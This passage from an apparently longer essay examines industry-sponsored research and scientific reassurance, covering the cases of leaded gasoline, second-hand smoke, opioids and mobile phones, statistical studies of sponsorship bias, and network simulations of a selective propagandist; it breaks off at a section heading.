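Kehoe had called the lead he found "normal", a word that can mean either common or natural. Patterson insisted on calling the levels people now had *typical* and the levels that existed before human contamination *natural*. Kehoe had shown only that the levels he found were typical.

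Patterson suspected that typical lead levels were already affecting people's brains, but he had not measured this or shown any other harm. The average American had about 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, and doctors recognised poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8. That is a very small margin for a whole population. Needleman and Gee quote a British royal commission which said in 1983 that it knew of no other toxin so widespread at even a tenth of the level that causes symptoms. Kehoe replied to Patterson that the human body had adapted to lead, but Patterson thought a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for that.

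In 1992 Patterson wrote to Needleman about what happened next. Men from Ethyl visited and tried to "buy me out through research support", and he refused. The Public Health Service and the Petroleum Institute then did not renew their contracts with him, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him fired. The sequence suggests retaliation, but it comes from Patterson's recollection and does not prove why each sponsor left.

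Patterson's paper still had an effect. Herbert Stokinger, a former head of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, regretted its publication but admitted that it would start a "large and necessary program of investigation". In June 1966, a week after Kehoe, Patterson testified before the same Senate subcommittee. He said that poisoning was the extreme end of a continuous range of effects, with no sharp point at which harm began. The first federal rule to limit lead in gasoline for health reasons came eight years after his paper, and American filling stations sold leaded gasoline until 1995.

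### The rule that did without Patterson

Bridbord and Hanson were new to the EPA when they drafted that rule, as they recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency's first proposal, in February 1972, aimed to keep airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. It relied on evidence that lead interferes with the making of blood once blood lead exceeds 40 micrograms per decilitre (100 millilitres), and on an equation that predicted blood lead from air lead. Industry witnesses attacked the equation, and independent scientists criticised it too. The industry witnesses had a valid point because the studies behind the equation did not allow for lead from other sources.

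The EPA asked scientists for new evidence, and in January 1973 it proposed a different rule, which would reduce the total amount of lead coming from cars without setting a limit for lead in the air. The EPA argued mainly that children swallow dirt and dust, which contained more lead near busy roads. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had recently linked lead in soil and house dust to lead in children's blood around a smelter in El Paso, Texas.

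Bridbord and Hanson thought Patterson was probably right, but they did not rely on his studies because they could not easily convert his results into a limit on lead in gasoline. They also feared that, after the industry's long campaign against Patterson, a successful court challenge to his work might overturn the whole rule. Their caution was sensible, but it meant that the industry had reduced Patterson's influence on the rule without refuting him. It also led the EPA to build its case on a wider range of studies.

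The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force a decision, and the EPA issued the final rule on December 6, 1973. The rule was meant to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent between 1971 and 1980. That autumn Americans were queuing for gasoline because of the Arab oil embargo. An industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, but the EPA estimated 30,000.

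Ethyl, DuPont and others sued over the rule, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anybody. In January 1975 three appeals-court judges set the rule aside. The full court restored it in March 1976, five to four, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The majority held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". This reversed the Kehoe paradigm, because the government had to show that leaded gasoline posed a serious risk but no longer had to wait for proof that it had harmed people.

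### Lead in children's teeth

In 1970, significant federal money for research on lead and children became available for the first time since 1925. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, used some of it to look for harm in children who had no symptoms of poisoning. He needed to measure past exposure, but a blood test on an older child may miss lead absorbed years before, as Liza Gross explains in a profile printed with Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008). Teeth store lead, and children shed them anyway, so Needleman collected baby teeth.

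In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), he and his colleagues compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead children scored significantly lower on an intelligence test, on measures of speech and hearing, and on a test of attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and reported more problems in children with more lead in their teeth.

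Needleman and Gee put the difference in IQ at about 5 points, which the industry dismissed as small. The loss might be small for one child, and no parent or doctor would notice it, but across a population it can double the number of children with severe difficulties. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering every score by 5 points raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and reduces the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

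Like all such studies, this one could not rule out every other explanation. Children with more lead in their teeth tend to be poorer, and researchers can only adjust for the differences they measure. The study appeared too late to influence the 1973 rule. It mattered more in the 1980s, when the industry and some officials wanted to relax the limits on lead.

### The charges against Needleman

Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had herself found an association between lead and lower IQ, published a critique of Needleman's study in 1981. She acknowledged to Education Week (1992) that she later received about $60,000 a year for about six years from a research organisation linked to the lead industry. Her main objections were that Needleman had left about 100 children out of his results and had not properly accounted for other influences on intelligence. Advisers to the EPA examined such criticisms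 in the mid-1980s, asked for new analyses of the data, and then accepted Needleman's findings.

The dispute resumed in 1990, when the federal government sued three companies over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, were witnesses for the defence and spent two days examining Needleman's printouts. They then accused him of unscientific conduct. The lawyer who sent their complaint to the National Institutes of Health belonged to a firm that had represented Ethyl and DuPont.

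The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, opened an inquiry in October 1991. Its first panel found no fraud but could not rule out misrepresentation. The university wanted to hold further hearings in private, but agreed to open them after Needleman sued and nearly 400 scientists signed a petition.

Needleman gave the most detailed account of the hearings in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992). His accusers had suggested he might have excluded children after seeing their IQ scores. He produced the computer instruction that selected the children, which appeared 24 times in the printouts. It excluded any child with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning, or a home where people spoke a language other than English. Needleman considered this proof that he had chosen the criteria in advance. The printouts show that he applied one rule throughout, but not when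 he devised it. Scarr agreed at the hearing that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. In May 1992 the board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct.

Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reports that in 1994 the federal Office of Research Integrity also cleared Needleman of misconduct, but found that he had misdescribed his methods and published incorrectly plotted graphs of his results. The office told him to correct the record in the journals concerned.

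Needleman's critics therefore had some valid points, regardless of who funded them. But correcting these faults did not remove the association with lead. Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist, put the 100 excluded children back into the analysis and reached the same conclusion. By 1992, according to Needleman, other researchers had replicated the work more than a dozen times. He had shared his data with other scientists but refused to give them to the lead industry, because he did not trust it to analyse them honestly. His distrust was understandable, but it meant that anyone who wondered about the excluded children had to wait for someone he trusted to check.

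The charges also took up Needleman's time. Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* quotes him as saying he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

### Blood lead falls with gasoline lead

The strongest evidence against leaded gasoline came from reducing the lead in it. Kathryn Mahaffey, a government scientist, had asked for a national survey of Americans' health to include a blood lead test. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by 50 per cent and average blood lead fell by 37 per cent. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, describes the two trends as closely correlated.

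Kehoe had said that people breathed in only about a twentieth as much lead as they ate and drank. If gasoline had contributed no more than that, removing its lead would have cut people's total intake by about 5 per cent. Even on Patterson's figures, in which air supplied 10 of the 31 micrograms a city dweller absorbed each day, halving the lead in the air would have cut absorption by only about 16 per cent. The actual fall was much larger, which suggests that lead from gasoline had also been reaching people through food and dust. Lead from other sources, including food cans, was falling too, so gasoline probably does not account for the whole decline, but such a rapid, nationwide decline is hard to explain without it.

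In 1974 two authors, including an Ethyl employee, attributed nearly all the lead in the soil around children's homes to house paint. Mielke tested this by collecting soil from gardens across the Baltimore area. He found that lead was concentrated in the inner city, in a pattern far too strong to be due to chance. A study in Minnesota then linked lead in soil to lead in the blood of children living in the same neighbourhoods. State legislators wanted to ban leaded gasoline, but federal law prevented them, so they petitioned Congress. Mielke testified before Congress in 1984, and the EPA's much stricter limits took effect in January 1986. By 1991 the average American child had 3.2 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, down from 13.7 in 1976.

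As blood lead fell, the level that worried doctors fell too. Kehoe had seen no poisoning below about 80 micrograms per deciliter. American health authorities used 60 in the 1960s, then 40 and 30 in the 1970s, 25 in the 1980s and 10 from 1991. The CDC lowered its figure to 5 in 2012 and to 3.5 in October 2021, less than a twentieth of Kehoe's figure.

The fall also gave researchers enough children with little lead in their blood to compare. A pooled analysis of seven studies found that children lost about 6 IQ points as their blood lead rose from below 1 microgram to 10, more than they lost between 10 and 20. Each microgram therefore did more damage at the bottom of the range. If lead had a safe threshold just below the levels at which doctors saw symptoms, the damage should have tapered off as blood lead fell towards it.

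The official figures have also depended on what was practical. Britain chose 25 micrograms as its action level in 1982, after a survey showed that nearly everyone was already below it. The CDC uses 3.5 to identify the 2.5 per cent of young American children with the most lead in their blood, so that doctors and health departments can help them first. That figure is not a safety threshold either, and it is about 14 times the natural level implied by Patterson's 1965 estimates.

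### The wives of Japanese smokers

Hirayama, who worked at Japan's government-run National Cancer Center, based his 1981 finding about second-hand smoke on 91,540 non-smoking wives he followed from 1966 to 1979. Wives of former smokers and of men who smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about 1.6 times as often as wives of non-smokers. Wives of men who smoked 20 or more a day died of it about 2.1 times as often.

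Few Japanese women of that generation smoked, so it was less likely that many of the wives secretly smoked. A husband's smoking also made no difference to his wife's risk of stomach cancer or heart disease, as it might have if smokers' households were less healthy in general. But fewer than 200 of the wives died of lung cancer, and Hirayama had not measured how much smoke any of them breathed.

The Tobacco Institute publicised a claim by the statistician Nathan Mantel that Hirayama had made a calculation error. Hirayama and other scientists answered the criticism in print. Privately, some people in the industry thought Hirayama was right. A Brown & Williamson lawyer recorded in a July 1981 memo that Franz Adlkofer, a scientist with the German cigarette industry, believed Hirayama's finding was correct and that the Institute knew it. The memo is second-hand evidence of what the Institute knew,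 but the lawyer had no obvious reason to invent it.

In 1986, only five years after Hirayama's paper, the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences each concluded that second-hand smoke caused disease. This was much faster than anything that happened with lead. Bero recounts that tobacco companies continued to resist, delaying the EPA's 1992 assessment and persuading a court in 1998 to set it aside on procedural grounds. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2002.

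### Trials of opioids after the reassurance had failed

The long opioid trials came too late to end the reassurance. American doctors had already begun to prescribe less, largely because so many people were dying. The trials tested whether the drugs worked better than the alternatives, a question that had received less attention than addiction.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs funded the SPACE trial, led by Erin Krebs and published in 2018. The trial randomly assigned 240 veterans with chronic back pain, or arthritis of the hip or knee, to a year of treatment with either opioids or non-opioid drugs, the latter starting with medicines such as paracetamol and ibuprofen. Doctors could adjust the drugs and doses in both groups. By the end, pain interfered with daily life about equally in both groups (3.4 out of 10 with opioids, 3.3 without). Pain itself was slightly worse in the opioid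 group (4.0 against 3.5), and those patients reported about twice as many side effects.

The patients knew which drugs they were taking. If they expected opioids to be stronger, that expectation should have helped the opioid group, which makes the result more convincing. But Krebs and colleagues did not enrol people who were already taking opioids long-term, so the trial does not show that such patients would do as well if they stopped. With about 120 people in each group, it was also too small to measure addiction.

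The OPAL trial, published in 2023, tested short courses of opioids, which often lead to long-term use. Australian researchers, funded mainly by the government's medical research council, gave 347 people with recent back or neck pain either oxycodone combined with naloxone or a placebo for up to six weeks. At six weeks, average pain was 2.8 out of 10 with the opioid and 2.3 with the placebo, so the opioid relieved pain no better than the placebo. A year after the trial began, 20 per cent of the opioid group and 10 per cent of the placebo group had questionnaire scores suggesting a risk of opioid misuse. Not everyone completed the questionnaire, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

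The best figures on addiction came from studies the manufacturers paid for. In 2013 the FDA, using powers Congress had given it in 2007, ordered makers of long-acting opioids to study the risks of long-term use. One study followed two groups of roughly 1,000 patients who had recently begun long-term opioid use. Within a year, between 1 and 6 per cent had become addicted, depending on the group and on how interviewers assessed them, and about 22 per cent had begun to misuse their drugs. Another study, based on the records of 220,249 patients, found that between 1.5 and 4 per cent had an overdose within five years, depending on the health plan.

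Neither study had a comparison group of similar patients without opioids, so they cannot show how much of this harm the drugs caused. But they addressed the question that people had used Porter and Jick's letter to answer. In July 2025, almost 30 years after it approved OxyContin, the FDA ordered manufacturers to add the findings to opioid labels.

### Why these studies found what others had missed

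Most of these researchers looked for smaller effects than the industry had, or followed people for longer. Needleman tested for differences of a few IQ points, whereas Kehoe had looked for visible poisoning. The FDA's studies followed people at home for a year or more, while Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital. Even when researchers are honest, a study designed to find acute illness will miss harm that develops slowly or looks like ordinary variation between people.

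Public money paid for most of the decisive work, but the FDA's studies show that money from the industry need not prevent a useful result. The manufacturers funded those studies because a regulator ordered them to, and they could not simply drop the question when the answer looked likely to hurt sales. Control over the question and the publication of the results probably matters more than whose money it is. (Waiting for a regulator also has a cost, since it took 12 years to get from the order to the new labels.)

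Coming from another field sometimes helped. Patterson did not share the toxicologists' belief that lead in the body was natural, and his work had taught him to distrust samples from ordinary laboratories. Needleman came from child psychiatry, where small changes in attention and behaviour matter. Krebs was a general physician, not a pain specialist. Hirayama is the exception, an epidemiologist doing ordinary epidemiology, and governments accepted his conclusion sooner than Patterson's. Outsiders may be most useful where specialists share a mistake, but the specialists are also likely to call them ignorant, as Kehoe did with Patterson.

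### Catalytic converters, forests and lawsuits

Lead came out of gasoline for commercial as well as scientific reasons. General Motors, which had helped to create the additive, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit its new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum in them, so the company now had a commercial reason to get rid of the additive. From 1975 most new American cars needed unleaded fuel, regardless of what people believed about lead's effects on children's brains. The health rule still mattered, because it also reduced the lead in fuel for older cars and would have remained in force if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

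Something similar happened in Europe. West Germany had limited lead in gasoline during the 1970s on scientific advice, but alarm over dying forests in the 1980s made the government want catalytic converters, which needed unleaded fuel. Britain was asking for unleaded fuel at the same time, after a public campaign about children's health. Needleman and Gee's chapter includes an account by Nigel Haigh, who thinks the European directive of 1985 might have failed or come later without both concerns.

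Patterson's evidence also needed institutions that could act on it. In 1925 the Surgeon General had no legal power to stop the sale of leaded gasoline, even if it proved harmful. By 1973 the EPA had that power, and an environmental group could ask a court to make the agency decide.

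## Whether sponsored research reaches different conclusions

Leaded gasoline, tobacco and opioids are well known because their makers' reassurances proved wrong. Few historians write about products that were as safe as the maker said, so these cases cannot show how often industry-funded research misleads people. Statistical comparisons of sponsored and independent studies can help estimate this.

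### What an odds ratio of 88 means

Review articles are useful for detecting sponsorship bias because they summarise much the same published evidence, so disagreements between them must come mainly from how their authors selected and interpreted that evidence. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

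Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of second-hand smoke. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 in the first group and 10 to 65 in the second, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero estimated the ratio at 88.4.

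A BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, said that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find second-hand smoke harmless, but this misreads an odds ratio. Affiliated authors found it harmless 94 per cent of the time and other authors 13 per cent, so affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to do so. The odds ratio is so large because almost every affiliated review found it harmless. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 477. If one more affiliated author had found harm, the unadjusted odds ratio would have fallen from 94 to 61.

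The tobacco industry objected that the independent reviews were the flawed ones, because studies that find no significant effect often go unpublished. Bero replies that about 20 per cent of the published, peer-reviewed articles on second-hand smoke reported non-significant findings, though these took about two years longer to appear. Her figure does not show how many such studies were never published, so she goes too far in calling the industry's argument invalid. But missing studies cannot easily explain why two groups of reviewers with access to the same journals disagreed so sharply.

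Since second-hand smoke does cause disease, these counts also give a rare estimate of how often each group judged a harmful product safe. Affiliated authors did so 94 per cent of the time. Even if they would always have judged a harmless product safe, their reassurance could have multiplied the odds of safety by at most 1/0.94, or 1.07. For the other authors, the limit is about 7.5. A reader in 1990 should therefore have given an affiliated author's reassurance almost no weight, but had no reason to treat it as evidence of harm.

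### Well-run trials that still favour the sponsor

Tobacco is an extreme case, and drug companies often sell products that work. The largest comparison in medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

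Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias comes in when authors write up what they found.

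The standard checklists for study quality cover how researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting what, how many patients dropped out, and whether any planned outcomes went unreported. The Cochrane team found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these points, though the sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment. The team concluded that the bias comes from something the checklists do not measure, so a regulator cannot remove it by rejecting poor-quality studies.

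Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a trial's outcome, beginning with the framing of the question. For example, if a company tests its new painkiller against too low a dose of a rival's, the new drug will probably look better even if the trial is run impeccably.

The choice of statistical standard can also affect a study's conclusions. In their earlier article on the technology industry, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, used a lenient significance level of 0.1 when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. When Meta and academics jointly looked for harm to democracy in the 2020 US election, they corrected strictly for the number of outcomes tested. They found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform.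 The uncorrected p-value was 0.015, but the corrected value was 0.076, so they reported no significant effect. The corrected result would have been significant at the 0.1 level that Meta's researchers had used for benefits. Strict correction is good practice when researchers test many outcomes, but applying it only to harms creates bias.

The Cochrane review is weakest on whether sponsored studies find fewer harms, the question most relevant to scientific reassurance. Only four papers addressed it. Their pooled ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been about a third less likely than unsponsored ones to report favourable results on harm, or nearly three times as likely.

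Research on food offers a clearer example. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle summarises a 2025 analysis of 44 studies of red meat and the risk of heart disease. Of the 15 independent studies, 11 found unfavourable effects and four were neutral. Of the 29 with links to the meat industry, none found unfavourable effects, six found favourable ones and 23 were neutral. A neutral result is enough for a company to say that nobody has shown its product to be harmful. However, the two groups of studies may have made different comparisons. One study could find no difference between beef and chicken while another finds beef worse than beans, and both could be right.

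The same difficulty affects the Cochrane review, because companies may mostly test drugs that already look promising. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by comparing trials that other researchers had already grouped together as similar. Across 2,725 trials, those with commercial funding showed effects about 5 per cent larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But where the funder could influence the trial, the effects were 12 per cent larger on average (interval 3 to 21 per cent). Andreas Lundh, the lead author of the Cochrane review, was also on this team, so he was willing to publish a result that weakened his earlier one.

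The team asked for confirmation, and a larger project is under way. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a database of 4,936 trials. It gives a preliminary estimate, based on about a fifth of them, that commercially funded trials exaggerate intervention effects by 10 per cent.

These smaller figures do not necessarily contradict Cochrane's, because comparing only trials of the same treatment for the same condition leaves out any advantage the sponsor gained by choosing what to test. The distinction between paying for a trial and influencing it also applies to the opioid studies that the FDA ordered, which manufacturers paid for but could not drop.

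Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* for abandoning the notion of funding bias altogether, and objects to treating private money as "a form of original sin". He is right that nobody can assume a particular sponsored study is wrong. But he relies on a single case study, which cannot disprove a tendency found across thousands of trials.

### Ties that readers cannot see

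Readers can discount sponsored research only if they know who sponsored it. About three-quarters of the articles on second-hand smoke did not disclose their funding. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked at how common hidden ties are today. They searched public records on the authors of 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, looking for anyone who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money, or published with their employees. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the journal's reporting period, which was three to five years depending on the journal.

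The study found such a tie for 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

Most of the 1,210 authors had no tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received money from, or collaborated with, each company. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total, and one had accumulated 33 company-years. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, was 0.919. Much of this inequality reflects the number of authors with no tie. If the 21 per cent with a disclosable tie had shared the support equally, the coefficient would still have been 0.79. It matters more that the well-connected authors were also the most prominent.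 Authors with three or more papers in these journals probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

Prominent scientists also edit and review other people's papers. Of 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34 per cent had a tie to one of the companies, and none of the published papers disclosed these ties. For editors with ties, about one in nine of the papers they handled were by their own recent co-authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no independent editor who had handled a recent co-author's paper. Of the 82 reviewers who had let the journals name them, about 30 per cent also had ties.

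From these rates, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure could overstate industry's influence. The most common tie was a past collaboration, so a scientist who had once written a paper with a Microsoft employee would count even when writing about Twitter, and an editor's old grant does not show that anyone changed the paper because of it. But the count of ties is probably too low, because public records showed only 14 per cent of the company-funded years that the team found on editors' CVs. Outsiders cannot check the classifications, since the team has withheld the data to avoid identifying individual scientists.

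Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined how ties to the companies varied by topic, but did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies. Ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, much of it experiments on people who share false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users rather than its product. It could also mislead readers of these journals about where the harm comes from, even if every paper was correct.

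### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Industry-funded studies of mobile phones, like those of tobacco, were less likely than independently funded ones to report effects. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radio waves phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, memory and hormone levels. Of the 12 experiments funded only by the telecommunications industry, four reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. This is an odds ratio of 0.11 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78), and adjusting for study quality changed it little.

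Huss and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which kind of funding produced more accurate results on whether phones were dangerous, since public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda. They did not conclude, as someone who had just read about tobacco might have, that phones were dangerous and the industry was hiding it.

Their measure was also crude, as they acknowledged. A researcher who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if phones have no effect (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). The typical publicly funded experiment reported ten outcomes, while the typical industry-funded one reported 17 or 18, which raises the chance to nearly 60 per cent. Outcomes in one experiment are usually related, so the true chances are lower, and if phones had no effect, one might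 expect about four of the 12 industry-funded experiments to report a significant result. The same count could also arise if the companies had left some unwelcome results unpublished.

In 2024 a team commissioned by the World Health Organization published a systematic review of mobile phones and cancer in people. Ken Karipidis of ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety agency, led the team, which reviewed 63 papers published between 1994 and 2022. ARPANSA (2024) announced that the team had found no association between mobile phone use and cancers of the head. The risk of the most-studied tumours did not rise with years of use or total time spent on calls, according to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*. Science Media Centre Spain's *Exposure to radiofrequency fields from mobile phone use is not associated with* (2024) reports that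 the team rated the certainty of the brain cancer finding as "moderate".

Industry money is unlikely to explain this result. Huss and colleagues had considered including studies of disease in the population, but found that almost all of them were publicly funded. Interphone, a large international study of brain tumours, was one exception. It received some of its money from phone manufacturers, but through a cancer charity and under agreements that guaranteed the scientists' independence, according to the funding note in *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*.

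Microwave News' *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) objects that many of the 2024 review's authors have close ties to ICNIRP, an international commission that recommends exposure limits. The objection is reasonable, because members of such a body may be reluctant to find that its limits were too lax, but it doesn't identify an error in the review's analysis.

The experiments Huss and colleagues reviewed measured short-term changes in the body, not cancer, and phones could alter brain waves slightly without causing tumours. The 2024 review therefore does not show that the industry-funded experiments were right, though it does show that inferring from the funding gap that phones cause brain cancer would have been a mistake. The gap was a good reason to ignore the industry's reassurance and look for better evidence, which also turned out to be reassuring about brain cancer.

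### Selected researchers and missing comparisons

If company-funded scientists reach conclusions friendlier to the company, it may have changed their minds, or it may have chosen scientists who already leaned its way, which is called industrial selection. A count of friendly conclusions would look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to compare what the same scientists concluded before and after they first took the company's money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or picked researchers who already shared theirs. The difference matters because a contract that guarantees freedom to publish protects scientists from pressure but does not prevent selection.

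Comparing funded with unfunded research can also fail to reveal a bias that has spread to both. Most of the articles that accepted pseudoaddiction disclosed no industry money. Someone who compared them with funded articles would have found the two groups largely in agreement, and might have concluded that funding did not matter.

Every comparison of this kind needs an independent group. Barnes and Bero had 75 reviews by authors with no known industry ties, and Huss and colleagues had 11 publicly funded experiments, barely enough for a comparison. In social media research, many researchers in the independent group need the companies' data, so the group is less independent than it looks. A count of AI safety papers would have the same weakness if most authors outside the developers depended on the developers' models.

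Hardly any independent research on leaded gasoline existed until Patterson and others outside the industry began to publish, so before then no statistician could have measured the bias in sponsored studies by comparing them with independent ones.

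## What simulation models show about honest researchers and a selective funder

A simulation can supply the comparison group that the history of leaded gasoline lacks. Modellers can run the same simulated scientific community many times, with and without a company in it, and any consistent difference between the two sets of runs must come from the company. They can also make every scientist honest, which is impossible in a historical study. But the simulated scientists behave only as the modeller has programmed them to.

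### Two treatments and a network of doctors

Most of the models are based on one that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied to science in 2007. In this model, doctors choose between an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one, which works either somewhat more often or somewhat less often. Each doctor starts with a random *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is that the new treatment is better. Those with a credence above 0.5 try the new treatment on a fixed number of patients each round. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing. All the doctors then update their credences from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

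A run ends when every doctor is at least 99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better, or when they have all gone back to the old one and no more evidence can arrive. If the new treatment is better, a few unlucky early results can still lead them all to abandon it wrongly. Zollman found that this happens more often when everyone communicates with everyone, because misleading results then reach the whole community at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes that his result holds only for difficult problems, with few scientists, small studies and little difference between the treatments.

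Suppose the new treatment really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A success is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the rival one, so each success multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. After *k* successes in *n* patients,

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(2*k* − *n*).

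The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. A doctor with a credence of 0.5 starts with odds of 1. If the doctor sees four successes in ten patients, those odds are multiplied by 1.5^(4−6), or about 0.44, which lowers the credence to about 0.31.

Such a result is common in small studies. Even though the treatment is good, about 17 per cent of ten-patient studies will have fewer than five successes, while less than 2 per cent of 100-patient studies will have fewer than 50. An unlucky small study does little to mislead readers who also see the others, because a typical ten-patient study has six successes and multiplies the odds that the treatment is good by 2.25.

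### Passing on the unlucky results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added two kinds of participant to this model. Policy makers do no research, but each of them listens to some of the scientists. They begin sceptical, with credences below 0.5. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and wants the policy makers to reject the better option. (In the case of tobacco, the better option would be to act on the evidence that smoking kills.)

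In the first version, the propagandist shares selectively, passing every unfavourable study to every policy maker. The studies are all genuine, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists. In runs with 20 scientists, ten trials per study and a true success rate of 0.55, the scientists reached the right answer, while policy makers who listened to only a few of them became convinced of the wrong one. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

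The example with a 60 per cent success rate shows how this can happen. If 20 scientists each treat ten patients, the propagandist will find, on average, three or four unfavourable studies per round, which together contain about 9.4 more failures than successes. Each scientist whom a policy maker listens to directly reports, on average, two more successes than failures. Four such scientists give the policy maker a surplus of eight successes, which is smaller than the propagandist's surplus of 9.4 failures, so the policy maker drifts towards the wrong answer. With a fifth scientist, the surplus of successes rises to ten and the policy maker drifts towards the right answer.

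If the number of scientists doubles, the propagandist has twice as many unlucky studies to share, and a policy maker has to listen to ten scientists to stay on course. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that a larger scientific community often left policy makers worse informed if they went on listening to the same number of people. Bigger studies are a much better protection. If each of the 20 scientists treated 100 patients, the propagandist could collect a surplus of only about 1.5 failures per round, while a single scientist would contribute a surplus of 20 successes. (There is an exception. When the two treatments are almost equally good, somewhat larger studies can produce more misleading results, because fewer of them end in an exact tie.)

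The time scientists take to agree also matters, because each extra round of debate pushes policy makers further from the truth if the propagandist's studies outweigh what they hear from scientists. Slow communication among scientists can keep them from settling too early on a wrong answer, but it can also hurt the public by prolonging the debate.

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as rational, which seems generous because they treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. Someone who knew that 20 scientists had each run a study, and that the propagandist passed on every unfavourable one, would draw the opposite conclusion from receiving only three or four, because a bad treatment should have produced about 13. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policy makers might adjust for selection in this way, and credit the idea to David Manheim. But real officials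 seldom know how many studies exist or who chose the ones they receive.

The policy makers also count some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence on the policy makers but could still mislead them.

Selective sharing in the model exploits chance variation in study results, which is only part of what companies do. Porter and Jick's letter misled people because it was about hospital patients, and a larger sample of them would not have fixed that.

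### Publishing only the failures

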